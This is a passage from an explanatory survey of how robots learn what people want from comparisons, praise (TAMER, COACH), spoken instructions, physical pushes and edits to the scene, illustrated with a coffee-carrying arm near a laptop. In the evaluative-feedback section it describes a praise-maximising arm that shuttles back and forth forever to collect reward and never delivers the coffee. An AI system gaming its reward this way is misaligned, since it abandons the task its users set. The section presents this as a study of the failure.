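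To see whether people noticed the difference, the researchers gave participants 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule. Fifteen people did this for a simulated driving task and a simulated throwing task, and 12 did it with the real Fetch arm. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, where they also judged the final results, they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The robot can use the same formula to decide when to stop asking. The designer sets a penalty for each question, to account for the teacher's time, for example, and the robot stops once the best remaining question is worth less than its penalty.

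#### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

Demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of what the person wants, and comparisons can then fill in the details. Bıyık and colleagues measured the benefit with simulated teachers and found that one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons, depending on the task. To match a robot given one demonstration and ten comparisons, a robot without the demonstration needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 in a reaching task with a simulated Fetch arm.

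More demonstrations didn't always help. With the simulated Fetch arm, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, though still faster than from none. The researchers attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations on that task. Several poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs extra comparisons to correct its estimate.

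The order of demonstrations and questions also matters. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last, provided the robot chooses questions by information gain and the teacher fits the noisily rational model. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot asks better questions when it already knows something about the person. Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulated grid worlds, where they let an algorithm choose at each step between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons later.

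The user study with the real Fetch robot supports the combination, although it has limits. Participants thought the robot did the task better after one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after five demonstrations, and they preferred to train it that way. But they didn't find it significantly easier, and several complained about the wait, because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15. The study also used the older volume rule, and one participant found it tricky to understand the comparison questions. Producing questions in batches, as *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* proposes, reduces the waiting, but the later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to the earlier ones.

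Comparisons work well for learning personal preferences, such as how high to carry the cup, when the robot can already do the task. They are much less suited to norms, because the teacher can only say which option is better. If both routes pass over the laptop, the teacher still has to pick one, and the robot learns which violation the teacher minds less. An "about equal" button doesn't solve this, since two routes can be equally good or equally unacceptable. The failure can be hard to notice, because the robot may predict the teacher's choices very well without ever offering an acceptable route.

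### Evaluative feedback

Evaluative feedback can be as simple as pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad", and the teacher doesn't have to know how to perform the task. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a simulated helicopter that only an expert can fly but other people can watch and judge. But this feedback gives the robot little guidance, since "bad" doesn't indicate what would have been better. The teacher also has to pay attention throughout, and may rate the same movement differently when distracted or tired.

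The hardest part for the robot is working out what the praise means. Treating it as an ordinary reward, to be collected as much as possible over time, can go badly wrong. Suppose the arm needs three steps to bring the coffee to the person. The teacher gives one point for each step forwards and nothing for a step back, and the arm values each point 10% less for every step it has to wait. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. Moving forwards and backwards forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, which approaches 5.26. An arm that maximises praise will therefore never deliver the coffee, even though the teacher praised only steps towards the person.

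#### Praise as a label: TAMER

Knox and Stone avoid this problem with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They reason that a person who says "good" has already considered where the action will lead, so the robot doesn't need to add up future praise. TAMER trains a model to predict how much praise the teacher would give for each action in the current situation, and the robot takes the action with the most predicted praise. In reinforcement learning terms, UT Austin describes TAMER as using a discount factor of 0, which means it ignores all later praise.

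When feedback arrives, TAMER compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. People take time to react, so if the robot acts several times a second, TAMER has to spread the feedback over the robot's last few actions. If the teacher gives no feedback, TAMER changes nothing, because the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied. In both tasks Knox and Stone tested, ordinary users trained agents to a good standard in fewer attempts than the agents needed when learning on their own.

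#### Praise as a comment on current behaviour: COACH

TAMER works best if the teacher's standards stay roughly the same, but Knox and Stone suspected that people expect more as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the learner's current policy influences the feedback people give. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), they showed this by recording feedback from people who watched good, average or bad behaviour.

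MacGlashan and colleagues built this finding into a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is the value of that action minus the average value of what the robot currently does in the same situation. The robot then updates its policy by

change in policy = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here f is the feedback, α is the size of the step, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of policy change that makes this action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way.

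The coffee arm example shows how this differs from TAMER. Suppose the teacher values a collision with the laptop at 0, a close pass at 4 and a wide detour at 8. At first the arm collides half the time and passes close by the other half, so its average is 2. A close pass then has an advantage of 4 − 2 = +2, and the teacher praises it. The first detour has an advantage of +6. Later, the arm takes the detour 90% of the time and passes close by the other 10%, so its average is 7.6. A close pass now has an advantage of −3.6, and the teacher objects to it. The detour's advantage is only +0.4, so the teacher barely comments on it.

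A COACH robot handles these changes well because even faint praise makes the detour a little more likely. But TAMER's prediction for the detour falls from 6 towards 0.4 as the praise fades. It can fall below the +2 learned for the close pass, and the arm may then go back to passing close to the laptop until the teacher objects again.

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change can improve) if people give feedback of this kind. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. TAMER suits a teacher who rates an action the same way every time, while COACH suits one whose standards rise as the robot improves.

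#### How people really praise and punish

Both methods assume that feedback is about what the robot has just done. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) examines whether human praise fits what reinforcement learning requires of a reward. In an earlier experiment on this question, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send positive or negative messages of any strength and attach a message to an object such as the bowl. The instructions clearly described these messages as feedback.

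Fifteen of the 18 people used the rewards as guidance anyway. They praised the empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie, which could only sensibly mean "pick this up next". If a robot arm carrying coffee reached a fork in its route and the teacher said "good" while looking at the detour, a learning method that credits the last action would reward the arm for reaching the fork.

People were also generous. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. This generosity makes learning harder for COACH, because each positive message makes the latest action more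 likely, whether or not it was a good one. Over many attempts, a constant bonus like this cancels out, but a robot arm gets few attempts and may settle on whatever it tried first.

People gave more feedback as the training went on, although the researchers had expected them to give less. Participants said they had realised that their messages were helping, even when Sophie showed no immediate change. All but one succeeded in teaching her, so people can partly make up for a learning method that misinterprets their feedback. But the experiment used a simulated kitchen with a fixed list of actions, where mistakes did no harm, and the results might have been different in a real kitchen.

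*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly what people mean by praise, using the back-and-forth problem from the coffee example. A teacher who sees praise as an incentive should avoid feedback that lets the learner earn points by going in circles, or fix it once the circling starts, while a teacher who uses praise to mean "that was correct" has no reason to do either.

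Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path. In some experiments they judged separate actions, and in others they watched a dog that improved over time. They also taught real learning algorithms, some designed to collect rewards and others to use feedback as information about the correct action. In all three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages. This is good evidence against simply adding up praise, and it fits TAMER's interpretation of feedback better than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

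Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found that trainers follow different strategies and that some use silence as feedback. Depending on the trainer, silence may mean that the robot is doing well or that it has done something wrong. TAMER ignores silence in either case, which is safe but wastes information. The robot could learn more by inferring which strategy its trainer follows.

Another option is to turn ratings into comparisons. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code for the gestures of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In five rounds, 250 people watched videos of the robot and rated how expressive, relevant and fluid its gestures were. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers paired gestures, marked the higher-rated one in each pair as preferred,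 and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. The gestures improved on all three measures. However, the researchers also gave the model summaries of the feedback, which could include written comments, so some of the improvement may have come from those summaries.

Evaluative feedback makes most sense when the teacher can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and when the robot can safely try things out. When this method fails, the robot often repeats a movement that earns praise without finishing the job, or returns to its earlier behaviour once the praise fades.

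### Spoken instruction

Telling the robot what to do takes the teacher the least time. Words can also state a general rule, such as "keep liquids away from electronics", whereas a demonstration or a comparison shows only particular routes around particular objects. Language is therefore the most natural choice for teaching norms that the teacher can put into words. It is less useful for teaching the exact height of the cup, because few people could say how many centimetres they would like.

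The robot has to connect the words of an instruction to movements and objects, a problem called *language grounding*. Baraka and colleagues describe a system in which a language model estimates how well each of the robot's skills fits the instruction, and a value function estimates how promising that skill is in the current situation. The system then combines the two estimates. An instruction can also add a new feature for the robot to track. A sign of poor grounding is that the robot follows some instructions well but ignores or misapplies others. "Be careful" could mean moving slowly, staying far from a laptop or holding a cup more firmly.

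A robot can also fail by taking words too literally. An arm that never moves satisfies the instruction "Stay away from the laptop." Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted a robot to stay still would have said so. A robot can make the same inference by considering what else the person might have said, which linguists call *pragmatic* reasoning.

Suppose the person could say either "stay away from the laptop" or "don't move". Staying still and taking the detour both fit "stay away", but only staying still fits "don't move". If the person wants coffee, the detour is worth 4 points and staying still is worth 0. If the person wants the arm to stay still, these values are reversed. "Stay away" is worth 2 points either way, because the robot averages over the two movements that fit. "Don't move" is worth 0 to the person who wants coffee and 4 to the person who wants stillness. With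 β at 1, the person who wants coffee says "stay away" 88% of the time, and the other person says it 12% of the time. If the robot starts at 50% for each and hears "stay away", it raises the probability that the person wants coffee to 88%. A robot that only checked which movements fit the words would stay at 50%.

### One formula for every signal

The calculation for instructions looks much like the one for comparisons because both use the noisily rational model. To cover other kinds of signal as well, Jeon and colleagues add a translation step to it:

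P(c) ∝ exp(β × R(ψ(c)))

Here c is the choice the person made, and ψ (psi) is a rule that translates it into a robot trajectory, or into a set of trajectories whose rewards the robot averages. A robot needs this rule because it can't calculate the reward of a sentence or a button press directly. To use a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which movement each option stands for.

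| Signal | What the person could have done instead | Movement the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shown any other path | The path the person showed |
| Comparison | Picked the other path | The path the person picked |
| "Good" or "bad" | Given the opposite mark | For "good", the path the robot took; for "bad", the path the person expected |
| Instruction | Said something else | The average of all the paths that fit the words |
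| Switching the robot off | Let it carry on | The path so far, followed by standing still |

In the last row, the person switches off the arm as it swings towards the laptop. This stops the movement, and the robot can also infer that the person would rather the arm stayed still than did whatever it was about to do. The robot can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. Someone could demonstrate a route on Monday, answer a few questions on Tuesday and switch the arm off on Wednesday, and all three would contribute to the same estimate of the weights.

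The formula depends heavily on knowing what the person's options were, and in many cases the robot has to guess. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. For example, the person who lifted the cup so their forearm would clear the laptop's screen couldn't have taken the low path that the robot assumes was an option. For demonstrations, the options include every possible path, which is usually far too many to add up, so researchers have to approximate.

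The formula fits praise less well than it fits comparisons. The robot can't see the path that the person expected, and people don't give praise only to compare the robot with their expectations. If a teacher gives positive marks 70% of the time, as Sophie's teachers did on average, the formula implies that the robot is usually doing better than expected, but early in training it is more likely that the teacher is being kind.

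β is also hard to set, because people are more reliable with some signals than with others. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a one-point difference in reward counted fifty times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration. That may be sensible when people are struggling with a keyboard, but a skilled operator's demonstrations would deserve more trust.

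Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. In practice, people choose how to teach, and that choice carries information. Someone who switches the arm off when they could have told it to move over probably thinks the situation is urgent. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot also learn from the person's choice of signal type. They warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

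The formula also doesn't solve the weighted sum's problem with norms. If the teacher says "never carry the cup over the laptop", the robot takes this only as evidence for a large weight on distance from the laptop.

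## Learning from a push while the robot is moving

Someone who sees the robot arm swinging a cup of coffee towards their laptop will probably push the arm away rather than stop to give a demonstration or compare two routes. The push moves the cup at once. It may also show how the person wants the robot to do the rest of the job, but most robots respond only to the force.

### A push as a disturbance

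Engineers usually build a robot arm to do one of three things when someone pushes it. It can resist, it can go limp and let the person move it, or it can use *impedance control*, which Losey and colleagues describe as the most common approach. Under impedance control, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path:

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

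K is the stiffness of the spring, and B is the strength of the damping. A low K makes the arm easy to push and safer to work beside. But a push changes only the actual position. The planned position is still above the laptop, so the spring pulls the cup back as soon as the person lets go. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the person would have to push with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, to hold the cup 10 centimetres to one side until the arm had passed the laptop.

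Returning to the plan after a push makes sense if the robot's reward function is right, because the push must then be an accident. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a robot whose reward function is wrong. If someone grabs its arm while it is spilling a drink, it goes back to spilling the drink once they let go.

### From a force to new weights

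Losey and colleagues assume instead that people push a robot because its reward function is wrong. Each push is then evidence about the person's reward weights θ. An ideal robot would keep a probability for every possible θ and take them all into account when planning, but this takes far too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. Their robot keeps only its best guess, plans a whole trajectory as if that guess were right, and revises the guess whenever someone pushes. It therefore has no measure of its own uncertainty, and it never chooses a movement in order to learn more about θ.

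The robot follows its plan with the same springy controller as before. When someone pushes, it first has to work out which trajectory they would have liked, because the reward function scores whole trajectories and the push happened at only one point. It does this by bending its own path:

intended path = robot's path + μA⁻¹U

U lists the person's force at each moment, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force over the neighbouring points, so the path bends instead of jumping, and μ sets how far a given force bends it. The start and end stay fixed. For example, if the path has five evenly spaced points and the push shifts the middle one by 10 centimetres, then with the matrix used in the experiments, the five points shift by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres.

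The robot then compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(robot))

The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path scores higher on that feature than the robot's own path, and goes down if it scores lower. The number α sets the size of the change.

This rule follows from the noisily rational model. Write ΔΦ for the difference in features between the two paths. The probability that a person with weights θ would bend the path in this way is roughly exp(θ · ΔΦ − λd²), where d is the distance between the paths and λ measures the person's reluctance to make large corrections. The robot also starts with a bell-shaped distribution around its initial guess θ₀, with variance α. The most probable weights are those that maximise

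θ · ΔΦ − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α

The effort term λd² has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update θ = θ₀ + αΔΦ. So α also measures how unsure the robot was about its first guess, and a less certain robot learns more from each push.

Finally, the robot plans the best trajectory for the new weights, and its spring now pulls the arm towards that trajectory. It plans from the original starting point, although the arm is already partway along. If it planned from wherever the person had moved the arm, there would be no gap between the planned and actual positions, so the arm would not resist. People need that resistance to feel where the robot is heading and whether they should keep pushing.

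Replanning makes this better than simply bending the path. In a simulated laptop task, a robot that only bent its path changed the part near each push and needed more pushes. The robot that learned weights followed the person's preferred route on its own after four corrections. In a simple simulated task where a fuller solution was possible, the shortcuts only slightly increased regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. The learning robot's regret was 0.62 on a normalised scale, against 0.55 for the fuller solution.

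The robot repeats the loop at every time step and treats each moment of pushing as separate evidence. A long push therefore has more effect on what it learns than a short one, even if both mean the same thing. Successive pushes can also be parts of one plan, as when someone lifts the cup over an obstacle and then lowers it. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and Canberk (2021) had the robot interpret a series of pushes together, assuming that people weigh an immediate improvement against how the whole task will turn out. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their preferences better with this method than when the robot treated the pushes as independent or waited to learn from the final trajectory.

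### Unintended learning

Suppose the coffee arm tracks two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. (The arm also has a fixed preference for short paths, which gives it a route to begin with.) The person wants the cup lower and presses down on the arm, but tips the cup slightly in the process. Closeness to the table rises by 0.4 and uprightness falls by 0.2. Updating both weights gives

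θ = (0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, −0.2) = (0.2, −0.1)

The robot has correctly learned to carry the cup lower, but it has also learned that a tilted cup is better than an upright one, so its next plan may tilt the cup on purpose. To undo this, the person has to push again in a way that raises uprightness by 0.2 without changing the height, which is difficult with a full cup. If an engineer had given uprightness a sensible starting weight, such as 0.5, the same push would only have lowered that weight to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the arm would still try to keep the cup upright.

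Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot picks the feature that the push changed most and ignores the rest. In the example, this gives (0.2, 0). The person can still correct the cup's angle with a later push. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would change its best path, then pick the weight that best explains the push, but that is too slow to do in real time.

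In simulation, both rules gave the same result when the teacher was perfectly accurate. With a clumsy teacher who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it, the robot that updated all features at once needed correcting during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature at a time.

However, the one-feature rule does worse than updating every feature when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed closeness by 0.2 and uprightness by −0.4, updating both would give (0.1, −0.2), while updating only the larger change would give (0, −0.2), so the robot would learn only the mistake. The rule also depends on how engineers scale the features, since measuring tilt on a wider scale could make it the largest change every time. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive. Both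 rules also assume that the robot tracks whatever the person cares about, because otherwise the push changes the weight on something else.

Mistakes like these matter more here than in RLHF. A push resembles a rater's comparison, since it indicates that the person's path is better than the robot's. But a chatbot company pools many raters' comparisons before training the model, so one careless answer has little effect. A push changes the robot's behaviour within seconds, and there may be no other evidence to outweigh it.

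### Two studies with people

Losey and colleagues first compared their learning robot with one that used only impedance control. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, worked beside a seven-jointed arm. In one task the arm tilted a cup, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Everyone tried each task twice with each robot, and the order of the robots varied. The learning robot had only one weight to learn per task, so this study didn't test the one-feature rule.

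People used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and its movements came closer to the desired ones. They also rated the robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better throughout:

| Rating | Impedance control only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
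| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the two about predictability were not. The gain in understanding was large partly because one of the statements on that scale was "The robot learned from my corrections", and the other robot couldn't learn. The reduction in effort is better evidence that the method is useful. The result on predictability makes sense, because a spring responds the same way every time, whereas a learning robot may change its whole route. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

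The three tasks also cover a skill (keeping the cup upright), a preference (carrying it low) and a norm (avoiding the laptop), and the same update handled all three.

In the second study, 12 people compared the two update rules. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced final weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule preserved the cup's angle better, but the robot learned the right height less well, possibly because some pushes changed the angle more than the height. The rule would then have discarded the height change that people intended.

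In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But they didn't push significantly less or feel significantly more successful. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, which may have influenced their pushes and ratings.

Both studies have a more basic limitation. The researchers couldn't look up anyone's real preferences, so they chose the "true" objective themselves, showed participants the desired movement and asked them to teach it. This gave them a correct answer to measure against, but it means the studies tested whether people can pass on a goal they have just seen, not whether a robot can discover what people want. Real preferences may be vague, may change as the person watches the arm, or may depend on what is in the cup. The robots also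 tracked only two or three features, all easy to understand.

### Finding out what the push was about

People often talk while they push, and a word such as "lower" can show which change they meant. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use language models to interpret what the person says. One model marks which features the words refer to. Another suggests how much each of those weights should change, and how confident it is. The robot then combines the suggestion with the push, feature by feature:

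change in weight = (1 − k) × v × ΔΦ + k × s

Here s is the change the words suggest. The number v plays the role of α, but is close to zero for features the words don't refer to. The number k lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the words are clear. Suppose the person says "lower" during the push from the earlier example, with v = 0.5, k = 0.5 and s = 0.3 for closeness to the table. The push alone would raise the weight by 0.2, so the combined change is 0.25. The weight on uprightness hardly changes, and this would be true even if the cup had tipped more than it came down.

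In simulations with a robot arm, the error in the learned weights fell from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.044 with pushes and words. Using the words only to select features barely helped, with an error of 0.100. Updating the weights from the words alone did as well as the full method, with an error of 0.043, though the language model still had a description of what the push had changed.

Real people benefited more from the combination. Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and spoken comments to teach a simulated car, and the combined method produced less error than either pushes or words alone. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. Participants found the combined method more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier or more predictable.

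Speed is a practical problem. Abi Nader and colleagues' system took about 3 to 6 seconds per correction to record the speech, transcribe it and run two language models. That is a long delay when the whole movement lasts 15 seconds, as it did in Losey and colleagues' first study. Abi Nader and colleagues hadn't optimised their code and expect to get the delay below a second.

A person might push the arm to slow it down or to make it take the cup to somebody else. Losey and colleagues' method can represent neither, because it bends a path between a fixed start and end and doesn't handle preferences about timing. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network to sort brief pushes into five intentions: guide the arm somewhere, make it keep a wider margin, slow it down, stop it, or switch it to another target. The network uses the force, where the person touched the arm, and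 how the push lines up with the robot's direction and possible targets.

It scored 0.904 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts all five intentions equally. The researchers also demonstrated it on a real arm that helped take apart a desktop computer. The fixed list makes a push easier to interpret, but a person whose intention isn't on the list will still get one of the five responses.

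### When people decide to push

The timing of a push also carries information, although it depends on more than the robot's current mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full payment. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

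People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people first corrected the good robot with about 15% of its path left and the poor one with about 4% left. They missed 3% of the good robot's failures and 11% of the poor robot's. They also corrected the good robot unnecessarily in 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

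The same push can mean different things at different stages, which makes it harder to learn from. As the coffee arm improves, its owner may start correcting small deviations they used to ignore, and the robot could mistake those higher standards for a new preference.

It also affects what a robot can learn when nobody pushes. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. At the reported rates, each person left about 5 of those failures uncorrected, along with about 16 successes, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected movements were failures. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. The paper reports 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, but those figures don't match its own rates of missed and unnecessary corrections. By the calculation here, the lack of a push is weak evidence of approval early on, when the robot still makes many mistakes.

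Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed a larger set of recordings with the same scripted robot, covering 120 people, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. They trained a model to predict whether and when someone would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the right hole. This model predicted corrections better than a model based only on the path's efficiency, which is closer to the usual noisily rational assumption. No single measure was decisive, and leaving out the distance to the hole improved predictions for all but the latest corrections. People seem to react more to how the arm is moving than to how far it has left to go.

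The researchers then used timing to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. For each possible goal, the robot estimates how likely the person would be to push at that moment if that goal were correct. An arm moving smoothly towards the red hole gives people little reason to grab it if red is correct, so an early grab makes another colour more likely. Before the person had finished the correction, combining timing with the position and direction of the grab identified the goal better than either alone. But timing made the inference worse when the researchers included corrections from the very end of the path. It also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the shape right beside its hole.

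Most people waited until near the end to correct the robot. In a later analysis of this dataset, only 876 corrections came before the robot had covered 90% of its path, which suggests that about three-quarters came in the last tenth. That would be a serious problem for a method meant to improve the rest of the current task, since hardly any of the task would be left. The problem may be smaller for the coffee arm, because a laptop under the cup is obvious halfway across the table, while a wrong hole becomes obvious only near the end.

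### Learning from the moments before a push

That later analysis, Wang's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), turns each correction into a series of comparisons. For the time after the push, the method treats the person's path as better than the one the robot had planned, comparing the two at 30 matching points. For the time before the push, it assumes that the person's opinion of the robot was steadily falling, so each moment should be better than the next. Neural networks then learn to score the robot's situation in a way that fits these comparisons.

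The motion after the push was best for inferring the goal. The 30-point comparisons had an error of 0.073, where 0 is perfect, while a single comparison between the whole paths had an error of 0.703. The motion before the push was best for predicting when someone would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, versus 1.18 seconds for the 30-point comparisons. A system that used the motion both before and after the push did well on each test, including with people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

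A weighted sum of the same features did much worse than a neural network at inferring the goal. With the 30-point comparisons, its error was 1.574, compared with 0.073 for the network. Update rules like Losey and colleagues', which also use a weighted sum, may have the same problem, although they use different features and learn from pushes one at a time.

The result for new people doesn't show that a robot can carry one person's tastes over to another, because everyone in the experiment had the same goal of matching the colours. The training also used the correct goals, and Wang hasn't yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

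The assumption about falling opinion can also mislead the robot. Suppose the coffee arm drifts towards the laptop while lowering the cup to the height its owner likes, and the owner pushes the arm away. Because the robot treats each step before the push as worse than the last, it may learn that lowering the cup was part of the problem.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

All the methods so far learn from changes to the robot's motion, which usually have several possible explanations. If a full cup stands next to the laptop, pushing the arm away from one also pushes it away from the other, so the robot can't tell which object the person was protecting.

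Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose letting the person change the scene. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects around until the movement is acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the arm's height, speed and path length can't be the explanation. People make these edits in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so they can put a cup in danger without spilling anything. They can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

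The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when trained on corrections to the robot, but one did when trained on edits to the scene. Engineers had given that model a list of relationships between the gripper and each object, including distance and the type of object. Two other models, which were more flexible and had to work out these relationships from the layout, learned to avoid too large an area.

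The flexible models did better on the conditional rule of avoiding the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers taught this rule by moving the robot, and added examples showing that the robot's position didn't matter when the cup was closed. The rule is closer to a norm than a fixed distance is, because it applies only when something could spill.

So far, Ngui and colleagues have made all the corrections themselves, and they plan a user study of when people would choose to move an object instead of the robot. Outside a teaching session, changes to the scene would be ambiguous too. Someone who slides a laptop out of the arm's way may be protecting it from the coffee, or may just want to use it.

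## Making sure the robot tracks what the person cares about

Most of the methods so far adjust the weights on a fixed list of features. No demonstration, comparison or push can set the right weight on a feature that isn't on the list, because the reward function has no term for that feature.

Suppose the coffee arm tracks only the cup's height and the length of its path, and the teacher guides it around the laptop. The detour is 1.4 metres long and the direct route is 1 metre, both at the same height, so their rewards differ only by 0.4 times the weight on length. Under the noisily rational model, the detour is more likely if that weight is positive, so the robot infers that the teacher prefers long routes. Ten more detours make it more certain. If someone then moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the arm may take a long route that passes over it.

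*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three faults in a robot's features. The robot may lack a feature for something the person cares about, have one for something they don't care about, or define one too narrowly. For example, it may track distance from the laptop when the person wants to protect all electronics.

With only a few demonstrations, an irrelevant feature may fit by chance, and the robot may give it weight when the correct weight is zero. If a wooden bowl always stood across the table from the laptop, every detour around the laptop also passed close to the bowl, and the robot may learn to seek out bowls. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) had a simulated coffee arm learn directly from the 97 numbers that described each moment of its movement, including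 the positions of its joints and of nearby objects. After the researchers moved the laptop, the arm scored 0.38, the same as a route picked at random, on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best.

A feature that is too narrow causes no trouble until the scene changes, for example when someone puts a phone on the table.

### Detecting a missing feature

In the noisily rational model, β measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) had the robot estimate it together with the reward's weights. If a person seems to act almost at random whichever weights the robot tries, they may care about something it doesn't track. The paper calls β the robot's *situational confidence*.

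The researchers tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot tracked the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot identified the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot didn't track, it spread probability over all the sets of weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

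The method was less reliable when people started from a different position. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Nobody would notice this mistake until the person sat somewhere else.

#### Learning less from an unexplained push

A robot has to judge a push within moments, so Bobu and colleagues used a quicker calculation. The robot works out how the push changed its features, and then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

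β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of joints, and λ measures the person's reluctance to push hard. For example, an arm has two joints and tracks only the cup's height, and λ is 1. If the person presses down with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, β is 2 / (2 × 0.99), or about 1. If the person instead pushes with a strength of 5 to turn the cup upright, and the arm happens to sink a little, β is only 2 / (2 × 24), or about 0.04, because a downward push of strength 1 would have lowered the arm just as far.

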